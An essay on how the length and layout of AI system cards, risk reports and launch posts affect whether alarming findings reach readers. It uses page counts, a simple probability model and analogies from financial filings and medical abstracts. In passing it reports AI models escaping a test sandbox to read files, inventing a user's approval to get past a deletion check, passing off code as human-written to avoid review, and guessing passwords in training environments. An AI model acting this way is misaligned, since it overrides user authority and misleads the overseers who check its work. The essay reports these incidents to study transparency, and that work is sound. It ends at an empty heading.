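# Whether alarming findings in long AI system cards reach anyone as a warning

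## What a system card is and how a finding travels from it to the public

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its own models, usually on the day the model comes out. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what went wrong in testing, what safeguards are in place and why the company decided to release it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use the term "system card". Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for a similar document, as Samadi notes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026).

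Some of these cards contain findings that would alarm an informed reader. Anyone can download the cards, but people may not learn of the findings because the documents are long, technical and full of routine results.

### From two pages to a release document

System cards grew out of a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a January 2019 conference, proposed that developers attach "short (one to two page) records" to the models they release. Commercial face-recognition systems had gone into use with systematic errors that came to light only when the people affected spoke up. The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and was meant for policymakers and the public as well as engineers. One of the two sample cards described a smile detector, a subject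 narrow enough that readers of a two-page card would be unlikely to miss much.

In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that a card should cover the whole system, because a product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions, and a model card leaves out too much of this. Its pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. The accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta wanted experts and laypeople to understand the same card, but admitted that this was hard because adding or deleting a single word could make a technical explanation wrong.

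OpenAI then adopted the name. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* traces the company's first system card to the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and OpenAI credited both earlier ideas in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The card for GPT-4, an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), was mainly about danger. In the abstract, OpenAI listed safety problems, including "risky emergent behaviors", and acknowledged that its countermeasures were limited and sometimes brittle. Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), and Anthropic's card of June 2026 had 319 pages in all.

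### The card and its neighbours

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, is fairly typical of current system cards. It opens with a four-page executive summary, then reports results in seven areas: catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model operates a computer by itself, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's own possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, but it also used outside testers' results in its risk ratings and launch decision. The company therefore chose most of the tests, all of the wording and what went into the summary.

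A system card puts worrying findings next to routine ones. In the summary's paragraphs on alignment, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for testing, to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A few lines earlier, it reports very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. A few lines after the sandbox incident, it gives accuracy scores on factual questions.

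A launch announcement serves a different purpose from a system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, black-hole physics and a 30-hour formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then turns to speed and price. "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of eight entries in the page's menu. OpenAI has added a short document between the announcement and the card, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Its *Deployment safety* web page also carries addenda to older cards alongside new cards. New information about a model can therefore come out in an addendum, after launch-day attention has faded.

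A risk report is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current version of its safety policy, covers security, safeguards and all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. It gives each category of danger an overall rating. Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, whereas a system card comes with each model. The misalignment chapter of the August *Risk Report* (2026) is a series of numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. An awkward fact may appear there as a qualification to a sub-claim, where a casual reader has little reason to look.

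Outside evaluators test a developer's models or check its reasoning, and publish under their own names. One of them, METR, reviewed a section of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version containing five passages that are missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone who reads only the developer's documents can miss what such reviewers add. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post in the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, compared Anthropic's November card with a METR report from a few days earlier. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's judgement in the card that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

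### Disclosure, salience, burial and uptake

An alarming finding is a reported result or incident that would raise an informed outsider's estimate of serious danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a good example from the August risk report. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges, and its staff read the 62 suspicious transcripts that did not come from its own teams' work or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

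Disclosure means making a fact available to anyone who looks for it, and Anthropic did that with the filter lapse. Salience is how likely a reader is to notice a fact without looking for it. The lapse was less salient because it was in Section 4 and most coverage, according to The Next Web, led instead on Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web judged the lapse the most serious thing in the document. That ranking is debatable, since Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, but outsiders can't debate it unless they have heard of both findings.

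A finding is buried when it is published in a form that makes readers unlikely to notice it, whether or not anyone intended that. The filter lapse was at most partly buried, since one outlet based a headline on it. A developer can bury a finding unintentionally by being thorough. In the post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, which suggests it was not trying to hide them. But the same post contains a complaint about having 186 more pages to read, almost all of them new material.

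Uptake happens when an audience knows of a finding and treats it as a reason to reconsider what it is doing. Someone who reads the headline about the filters and turns to the next story knows of the finding, but this is not uptake. Anthropic has said it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. Uptake would be another company checking its own contractor platforms. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable, though one could have checked without saying so. People disagree about whether disclosure without uptake is a warning.

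### Six links, and how each can break

Between the developer's test and a change in anyone's conduct, six things have to happen.

1. The developer publishes the finding. It may never have run the right test, or it may leave the result out. In August Anthropic redacted one incident completely, although the Claude model that it had asked to review the draft rated that incident among the most informative about alignment.
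2. Someone reads the passage. Much depends on relay readers, the newsletter authors, researchers and reporters who read a long document and tell a larger audience what is in it. They skip too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the 319-page card, Mowshowitz announced a plan to gloss over whatever had not changed much.
3. The reader recognises the finding as alarming. "Low" risk sounds soothing to anyone who does not know that the last rating was "very low". A remark about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it, looks like trivia unless the reader knows that it weakens what the tests show about ordinary use.
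4. The reader passes it on. Some readers have no audience. Others assume that everybody knows already, or find something else in the document to lead with.
5. The audience receives it. A summary can have the same trouble as the original: Mowshowitz's post on the November card has a table of contents with 37 entries.
6. The audience treats it as a reason to act. People may doubt the finding, think it somebody else's business, or have no means of doing anything about it.

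A finding can also reach the public quickly, and one attentive reader can be enough to start the process. Anthropic released its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Jonathon Ready picked out a passage about new safeguards that make Claude less effective when a user wants help developing frontier language models, and pointed out that the user would never know. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) shared a long excerpt of the passage on June 10. On June 11, Anthropic added a changelog to the front of the *System Card* (2026), noting that the earlier text had described the initial version of these safeguards. The dates are consistent with readers' objections having influenced the company, but they don't prove it. The detail was also more a grievance for developers than a sign of danger.

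### The chance that somebody notices

How likely is a document to get at least one such reader? Let n be the number of people who read it, and q the chance that any one of them notices the finding and recognises it as alarming. A single reader misses it with probability 1 − q. If readers miss things independently of one another, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one catches it is therefore

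1 − (1 − q)^n

Every number from here on is invented, to show how the formula behaves. Put q at 2%.

| Readers (n) | Chance that at least one catches the finding |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 64% |
| 500 | nearly 100% |

Catching the finding gets it only as far as one person's head. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it then gets passed on, and a 30% chance that uptake follows. With 50 readers, the whole chain holds with probability 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. Going from 50 readers to 500 raises that to 15%, and more readers cannot raise it further, because 0.5 × 0.3 is the most that the later links allow. (This treats passing on as a single coin toss. If each person who catches the finding decides separately whether to tell others, the figure for 50 readers is about 12%.)

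Real readers differ from these imaginary ones in ways that both raise and lower the chance that somebody recognises an alarming result. Unequal expertise raises it. If 49 readers have no chance of recognising an alarming virology result, and the fiftieth is a virologist who is certain to, the average chance is still 2%, but somebody always recognises it.

The formula's more serious flaw is probably that it treats readers as independent. Many people counted as readers of a system card have read only someone else's summary of it. If 45 of the 50 rely on one summary that omits the finding, the effective n is 5, and the probability falls from 64% to 10%.

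People who open the full document may also skip the same pages. Mowshowitz, who has covered many of these cards, concentrates on what is new in each, and dismissed the training section of the November card in one sentence as essentially unchanged. This is a sensible way to read, so other experienced readers will tend to make the same choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the finding sits in a section everyone skips, where q, each reader's chance of catching it, is zero, and that q is 4% everywhere else. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 readers catches the finding is now about 44%, and adding more readers could not raise it above 50%.

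## How length lowers the chance that any one finding is noticed

Most people who open a system card have limited time to read it. Once the card is longer than they can finish, each added page lowers q, the chance that a reader catches a given finding. Suppose readers pick pages at random and q is 2%, as in the invented example above. If the card doubles in length and reading time stays the same, q falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent readers catches the finding drops from 64% to 39%. If the length doubles again, the chance falls to 22%. With 500 readers, it would still be 92% after both doublings, so extra length lowers the chance most when a card has few readers.

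People start with the summary of a system card, then look for what is new or what they know about. When the card gets longer, a finding in one of those places is only slightly less likely to be noticed. The chance that a finding anywhere else is noticed probably falls more than it would if people read at random.

### From six pages to more than 300

Anthropic's cards show the growth most clearly. They went from six pages in June 2024 to about 120 in May 2025, for the joint card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release largely because of its skill at hacking. A page of corrections the next day brought the card to 245 pages. Anthropic's corrected version of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ends on page 317, though people usually give its length as 319 pages.

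The cards that followed were shorter. At the end of June, Anthropic published a 145-page card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, and in July it published a 194-page card for Claude Opus 5. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had 212 pages, a third fewer than its predecessor. The contents lists in Anthropic's cards give every chapter's starting page, so readers can work out how long each chapter is.

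| Pages on | April (Mythos Preview) | June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | September (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | 42 | 31 |
| Cyberattack skills | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests and safety of agents | 17 | 29 | 31 |
| Alignment | 91 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 56 | 40 |
| Everything else | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| **Total** | **245** | **317** | **212** |

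The alignment chapter accounts for 70 of the 105 pages that disappeared between June and September. It was still the longest chapter in the September card.

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, from the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 "model and system cards". Anthropic's were the longest on average. They also found that "system cards" averaged about 30,700 words, which doesn't match the total, since 476,000 words across 22 cards is about 21,600 per card.

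The most likely explanation is that the higher average covers only documents titled "system card" and leaves out the "model cards" of companies such as Google. If system cards average 30,700 words, the total can include at most 15 of them. With 15 system cards, the other seven documents would average about 2,200 words, and with 12, the other ten would average about 10,800. In both cases, a typical model card is far shorter than a typical system card.

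OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, the Free Systems website that displays the finished trading cards. That is below the system-card average, so Anthropic's cards must be raising the average.

An adult reading at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for non-fiction, needs a little over two hours to read 30,700 words and 33 hours to read the whole collection. In the first days of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. Reading OpenAI's card and an Anthropic card of average length would have taken about four hours, and Anthropic's card, at 212 pages, was probably longer than average. Google's and Meta's documents would have added to that time. These estimates are also too low, because 240 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and much of a system card consists of tables,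 charts and references to other documents.

Length also makes it harder for the people who write the cards to notice errors. When Anthropic published the June card, it rated the risk from misalignment "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the chapter being summarized. Two days later the company issued corrections, including one to the spelling of "behaviour", but missed the wrong rating. The rating was one of the most important judgements in the document and appeared on the third page, yet Anthropic didn't fix it until June 25, sixteen days after publication.

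### Why the cards grow

Some of the growth comes from new kinds of test. In April Anthropic added a 20-page chapter of staff impressions, reasoning that formal tests often fail to capture a model's character. Two of those pages describe how the model responded to repeated messages of "hi". The company also gave ten pages of an appendix to tests of ordinary conversation, though it considered them less important for a model that only a few partners could use.

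Incidents lead to more tests. By September, incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less sure about alignment, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had a new section on hacking outside the limits of a task. The headings in Mowshowitz's post on the November card go down to section 6.6.4.9, and they include the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code.

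The early cards did not cover model welfare. Its addition helps explain why a 2026 card is longer than a 2024 one, but not why the June card was longer than April's, since the welfare chapter shrank in between. The larger increases were in capabilities (41 more pages) and alignment (28 more).

Some of the text in a system card is there because of rules. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, and that discussion usually appears in the system card. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and their results need space in the card too.

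Automation makes all this material easier to produce. Anthropic uses AI to interview its models about their circumstances and to run large audits of their behaviour, and it includes Claude's review of the alignment chapter. Companies may also be using AI to draft the cards, which would further reduce the work per page, though there is much better evidence for automated testing than for automated drafting. Readers can also use AI to search 300 pages in moments, but a search works best for someone who already knows what to look for, so a finding can be disclosed without being noticed by readers who aren't looking for it.

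Developers have little incentive to keep system cards short. Adding a page takes them very little work, and other people have to spend the time reading it.

### Two accounts of how volume hides things

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, examines the many laws that make lenders, doctors and sellers give people information. It describes two problems of quantity. The overload effect occurs when a single document contains more than a person can take in, so the person skims it or gives up. The accumulation effect occurs when there are many documents. Each might be manageable alone, but reading one leaves less time for the others.

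Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about consumers and patients, who rarely want to read disclosures at all. The readers of system cards are mostly professionals and enthusiasts, who are better at coping with a long document. They may suffer more from accumulation, however, because they are the ones trying to keep up with every company. In the twelve weeks from June 9 to September 1, Anthropic alone published four system cards with a combined 868 pages, plus a risk report of 186. Of the 28 models on Free Systems' website, 17 came out between June and September 2026. (The set leans towards recent models, so this overstates how sharply the pace has picked up.)

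The number of findings also affects which ones readers pass on to others. An article can lead with only one finding, and most of its audience will remember no more than two or three. In August, the higher misalignment rating got more headlines than the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. A finding can miss the headlines even if every reporter has read the whole card.

A second account comes from the communication scholars Cynthia Stohl, Michael Stohl and Paul Leonardi, who argued in *Managing Opacity* (2016) that making more information visible can make an organisation less transparent, because the important pieces get lost among the unimportant ones. They distinguished between inadvertent opacity, a side effect of publishing a great deal, and strategic opacity, in which an organisation does so in order to distract. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, which is one reason to define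 burial by its effect on readers.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Cutting almost anything helps if the problem is overload, but what gets cut matters a lot if the problem is a finding's surroundings. The September card ends with about three pages of web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one test. Removing them would shorten the card but barely help anyone find anything, since readers can see at a glance that they can skip the list.

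A finding is probably harder to notice when the material around it is similar. On page 40 of the June card, Anthropic describes Claude trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. This was an attempt to deceive the people checking its work, but it appears as the third of five examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. In another example, Claude risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory. Someone who has just read two examples of careless verification could easily take the third for another one.

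### What investors miss in company filings

Nobody has run a field study of who notices what in system cards. The best evidence from a comparable setting comes from the stock market. Publicly traded American companies must file an annual report, called a 10-K, and quarterly reports, called 10-Qs. Investors can sue if a company leaves out a foreseeable problem, so companies have a strong incentive to include even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). The 10-K has grown about six-fold in length since 1995.

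In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen used the complete history of these filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies typically repeat whatever they reported last time, so Cohen and colleagues reasoned that any change to the text was somebody's choice and might be informative.

They tested this by comparing each company's filings over time, using four measures of text similarity. They then separated the companies that had changed their language, the "changers", from those that had mostly repeated themselves, the "nonchangers". Finally, they calculated the return an investor would have made by buying shares in the nonchangers and betting against the changers.

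The most profitable version of the investor's strategy earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what standard models of risk and return would predict. Less favourable versions earned 0.18% to 0.55% a month, according to LeCompte's *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, a summary of a 2018 draft. Changes to the annual reports also predicted later earnings, profitability, news and bankruptcies. The filings therefore contained information about trouble ahead that anyone could have read on the day they came out.

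If investors had noticed the changes, prices should have moved when the filings appeared, but Cohen and colleagues found no such effect. The returns came only later, when news, events or earnings revealed the same information in a form that people did notice. This counts against the idea that the returns were simply a reward for holding riskier shares, because such a reward should build up steadily rather than arrive with the news.

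*Lazy Prices* shows that important facts can go unnoticed in long public documents even when professionals have money at stake. It doesn't show that length caused the inattention. That would require comparing the same news in short and long filings, and companies don't file two versions. Investors might ignore a ten-page 10-K too. Laboratory experiments on complex text can get closer to a cause, but they are less like real life.

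That probably also holds for system cards, whose readers usually have less to gain from finding a problem. A fund can profit the same day from spotting trouble in a 10-K, whereas the reward for spotting an alarming result in a system card may be a popular post.

System cards also have some advantages over 10-Ks. Thousands of American companies file reports several times a year, but only a few dozen AI models a year attract much interest, so a flagship model's card probably gets far more attention than an ordinary 10-K. Readers who pass findings on to others, such as Mowshowitz, also look for changes, which the investors failed to do.

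Looking for changes works less well for system cards, though, because Anthropic swaps tests and moves subjects around from one card to the next. The results on harmful requests were in an appendix in April and had their own chapter in June. An automatic comparison of those two cards would flag a great many differences, most of them harmless. Some passages do repeat, such as the descriptions of Anthropic's web crawler and its policy on crowd workers, which use nearly the same words in April, June and September.

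Readers can also miss a result that gets slightly worse with every model, because no single change looks like news. On the biological tests in the November card, Mowshowitz found modest increases throughout, commented that "the frog continues to boil", and doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance. An old finding that has stayed just as bad is even easier to miss if readers have learned to skip whatever looks familiar.

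Cohen and colleagues could use share prices to see when investors caught up with information that had been public for months, and to estimate what the delay was worth. For system cards, there is no comparable record of when people learn that a model has tried to deceive its reviewers. The only buried findings anyone can list are those that somebody eventually found, and the number still buried is unknown.

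### What a shorter card might leave out

Developers who publish long cards can reasonably argue that someone may still notice a finding on page 200, whereas outsiders have no chance of noticing one that the company left out. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2025, was six pages long and quick to read. According to Campsie and colleagues, the first Grok model with extensive documentation was Grok 4.6, in August 2026. xAI's earlier cards buried hardly anything, but only because they documented so little.

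A longer card lowers the chance that a reader sees any one finding, but it doesn't necessarily lower the number of findings they see. Suppose a 120-page card contains four alarming findings and a 240-page card contains eight. Someone who reads 60 pages at random will see two of them, on average, in either card. If many people read different pages and compare notes, they will learn more from the longer card. But if the extra 120 pages are padding, the longer card has only four findings, and the same reader will see one on average. A card's length therefore matters less than whether the added pages contain findings.

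Experts also need detail that is useless to everyone else. A virologist who wants to judge a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to know who took part, how long they had, and how the graders scored the answers. A summary sentence saying that the model stayed below the threshold doesn't give the virologist enough information to dispute the result. Few people will read the pages with this detail, but they are the people most likely to spot a mistake in them.

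Anthropic's own cuts illustrate the risk. In June the alignment chapter had separate sections on whether the model lies about its identity, its honesty when working on Anthropic's internal systems, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The September alignment chapter has no headings for these topics. Anthropic may have had innocent reasons, such as finding the results dull, covering them under other headings, or not having an outside partner's results in time. A reader of the shorter card can't easily tell, and most readers won't think to compare the two contents lists.

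Critics who complain about length should therefore take care not to encourage companies to leave out awkward findings, which are the easiest to cut when a company wants a shorter card. A company that gets complaints about 317 pages, while its rivals get none about a few thousand words, may decide to publish less. Free Systems' trading cards avoid this problem because the company's full document remains available to anyone who wants to check the cards against it.

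## How placement in summaries, footnotes and appendices changes who sees a finding

Two findings in the same card can have very different audiences. Most people who open Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 will probably look at page 2, where the executive summary starts. Far fewer will get to page 102, where Anthropic reports that around half of the simulated computers on which it trained the model either rewarded cheating or left a way to cheat available.

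Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people open the card, 40 of them read the summary, and each of the 50 has a 5% chance of reading page 102. A finding in the summary then has 40 readers, and a finding on page 102 has two or three on average. But if people choose their pages independently, the chance that at least one of them reads page 102 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Moving a finding from the summary to page 102 therefore reduces the number of people who read it by much more than it reduces the chance that anyone does, and everyone else depends on those few readers to pass it on.

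### From the launch post to the changelog

The launch post probably has the most readers, including customers checking the price and reporters who have to publish within hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) puts safety fourth of its six sections. It opens with coding, knowledge work and scientific research, then turns to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

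A danger can appear near the start of a launch post when it explains something customers will notice. In the third paragraph of its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. It needed the warning to explain why a weaker model would answer some of its customers' questions.

Most policy staff, general reporters and curious customers probably read no further than the executive summary. OpenAI's short safety overview for GPT-6 Astra serves a similar purpose as a separate document. Position within a summary matters too. In the September card, the change in the misalignment rating is in the last two sentences of a long paragraph that starts with chemical and biological weapons.

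Specialists often use the contents list to skip to their own subject and read the opening of that section, so the headings affect which findings they see. Readers can guess that something went wrong from "Incident reported during external testing", but not from "Computer-use environments", the heading above the training problem on page 102.

The people who read the body text are mostly specialists, rival developers and relay readers. Tables and charts are harder to rank by visibility, because someone skimming a page may look at the chart first but will notice a bad number only by comparing this model's bar with the previous model's.

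Footnotes usually have even fewer readers, partly because so many are just references, but two in the September card contain important details about METR's testing. In the executive summary, Anthropic cites this testing as consistent with its view that the risk from automated AI research is low. METR's account of the testing starts on page 40, and a footnote there explains that METR did not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In another footnote, METR says it also used information it cannot disclose to gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think METR checked more than it did.

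A footnote gets more attention when it appears somewhere many people look. At launch, Anthropic published a benchmark table with a footnote about the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Less than a day later, the developer and blogger paddo wrote a whole post about that footnote, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Fable 5.1 had scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

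Appendices mainly attract people who want to repeat a test or check its settings. Corrections may have the smallest audience, because most readers have finished with a document before it is corrected. In June Anthropic put its changelog at the front of the corrected card, where new readers would see it, but people who had already read the card had little reason to open it again.

A correction can also appear in a different document from the mistake. On page 85 of the September card, Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, an outside security company, found an error in its evaluations for earlier cards. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to reason before answering. People who read only the earlier cards won't learn this unless Anthropic has corrected those cards too.

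### Six findings in the September card

The table traces six adverse findings through the September card. They include the most serious findings in the alignment chapter, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of bad news Anthropic puts in its summaries.

| Finding | In the executive summary? | Where the details are |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", no longer "very low" | Yes, page 2 | Pages 42–44 |
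| The model invented a user's approval to get past a check | In general terms, page 3 | Page 95 |
| The model read files outside an outside partner's sandbox | Yes, page 4 | Page 96 |
| The model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models | Yes, page 4 | Page 92 and the honesty section |
| The model handles long conversations about biological weapons worse than its predecessor | Only as "some differences", page 3 | Page 63 |
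| Some training environments rewarded the model for guessing passwords | No | Pages 90, 92 and 100–102 |

None of the six findings appears only in the appendix. Three are plainly in the summary, and a reader who stopped there would know the document's most important judgement, the new rating.

Reading past page 2 can sometimes leave a reader less alarmed. On page 43, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating in August because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

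Some details of the sandbox incident make it more alarming, and others make it less so. The partner had let the model send code to a compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. In theory, the same flaw could have let it run any code. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier without anyone noticing. But neither model tried to hide what it was doing or changed anything outside the evaluation.

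The summary obscures the invented approval most. On page 3, Anthropic reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". In one case on page 95, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model satisfied the check by quoting the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The summary is accurate and gives the rate, below 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. But a reader could take "overstating" to mean the model had read too much into a vague instruction, when in this case it had made up the instruction.

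The biological weapons result is harder to find. In the summary, Anthropic says the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, "with some differences". On page 63, it lists biological weapons as one of three areas where the model did worse. A chart shows that, without the instructions Anthropic adds on its consumer website, the share of conversations handled appropriately fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. With those instructions, it fell from 92% to 89%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the drop does not show that the public can get help with biological weapons from the model. A biosecurity specialist would still want to know about a fall of 21 percentage points, but would have little reason to look for one after reading "some differences" in the summary.

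The password guessing is the only one of the six that Anthropic left out of the summary altogether. The company trains its models to operate a computer by giving them tasks on simulated desktops and rewarding success. Some tasks began at a login screen, but the instructions lacked working login details. Models that guessed common passwords, or in more extreme cases created new access keys, did better than models that didn't.

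Anthropic then tested whether the behavior also occurred on other simulated computers. All its production models tried to guess login details in every run, and in around 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 tried a more serious hack. The company had checked the environments with older models that weren't good enough to find some of the tricks. After auditing every environment, it withdrew the affected ones from future training runs.

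Anthropic evidently thought this finding was important, since it comes first in a paragraph about "several worrying behaviors" at the start of the alignment chapter. The summary omits it, despite having room for a long paragraph on model welfare. Anthropic may have left it out because it saw it as a training problem it had already dealt with and used the summary for how the finished model behaves, but the finished model still guessed passwords in the tests.

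Summaries can also easily leave out doubts about a rating, because the doubts take longer to state than the rating itself. In its summary, Anthropic says it still considers the risk from automated AI research low. It doesn't add until page 34 that it is less confident of this than in earlier reports, because models have outgrown its most concrete tests and it sees early signs of a possible acceleration.

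The alignment chapter doesn't describe two cases of concerning behaviour that Anthropic's staff had grouped with the sandbox incident. Claude Mythos 5 mentioned them when Anthropic asked it to review a draft of the chapter. Anthropic replied that outside partners had observed both cases, that it needed a third party's approval to describe them, and that neither was as concerning. Readers of page 94 therefore know that the cases exist but can't judge them.

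### What the first news stories led with

Three early stories about the release don't fit the idea that placement decides coverage. If it did, we would expect reporters to have written about the findings in the summary and missed the rest.

iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) puts savings of up to 45% in its headline, and mentions a new programme for life scientists in its short description. Boero (2026), in *Anthropic dévoile Claude Fable 5.1 et Claude Mythos 5.1*, a story for the French technology site Clubic, leads with coding, price and scientific research. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) starts with the difference between the two versions and who can get them. None of the six findings appears in any of the three headlines or opening summaries, not even the rating on page 2 of the card.

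Time is one likely reason. According to paddo, Anthropic released the models at 11:03 a.m. Pacific time, and iClarified published its story less than two hours later, which is too little time to read 212 pages unless the writer had an advance copy. Space is another, as eWeek labels its article a four-minute read, or about 1,000 words.

The September summary also repeated a rating that was already public, since Anthropic had raised it to "low" in the August risk report, and reporters had a new model to write about. Three stories from technology sites can't show how every newspaper covered the release, but they do show that a prominent finding in a card can be missing from the top of news stories.

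A reader with more time or a narrower interest can find results outside the executive summary. Besides the Terminal-Bench footnote, paddo picked out a result from the middle of the card: when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, an older model usually answers instead, and attackers had more success against the older model. Anthropic does not mention this in the executive summary, where it calls the new model its most robust yet on one external test of such attacks.

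But in the short description of the post, paddo overstates the result by claiming that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. This is true of the two coding tests, but Anthropic reports that in a web browsing test, only 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a fallback. A relay reader can bring a result from page 86 to people who would never have opened the card, but they then rely on the relay reader's version of it.

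### Evidence from company accounts and medical trials

Comparing findings within one card can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of importance, because developers presumably put what they think matters most at the front. Accounting offers a better test. A company recognises a loss by including it in the totals of its accounts, and discloses a loss by describing it only in the notes. Investors might pay less attention to the notes because of their position, or because the amounts there are usually less certain.

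Jeremy Michels (2017), in *Disclosure Versus Recognition*, studied events whose placement managers could not choose. If a fire destroys a factory just before the company's financial year ends, the company has to recognise the loss in its figures. If the fire happens just after, the company describes it in a note. Michels found that share prices initially reacted more strongly to the events that companies had to recognise.

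That is good evidence that the choice between accounts and notes matters even when the events are similar, but where people look may not explain all of the difference. A recognised loss also lowers the reported profit, which databases and trading programs pick up automatically, and auditors may check the loss more carefully. A system card has no equivalent figure that changes when a developer moves a finding from an appendix to the summary. The closest thing is an overall risk rating.

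*Abstracts in High Profile Journals Often Fail to Report Harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined a random sample of 363 randomised trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. Of the 243 articles that reported harm in the main text, only 130 (53.5%) also reported it in the abstract. The share rose to 75.9% when the harm was statistically significant, but about a quarter of those abstracts still left it out.

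Commercial interest doesn't seem to explain the omissions, since trials with drug-company funding were somewhat more likely than publicly funded ones to mention harm in the abstract. Researchers may have used the abstract's few hundred words for the question the trial was designed to answer, usually whether the treatment worked. A system card has more room, but its summary may also give the results of planned tests and leave out a problem that turned up along the way. Anthropic came across the password guessing this way, while manually reviewing a training run.

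The study measured what the abstracts contained, but didn't track what doctors missed. Together with Michels's result, it makes a fairly strong case against leaving findings out of a summary. Authors omit a good deal of bad news from summaries, and even investors with money at stake respond less to facts in the notes.

### Whether appendices bury findings

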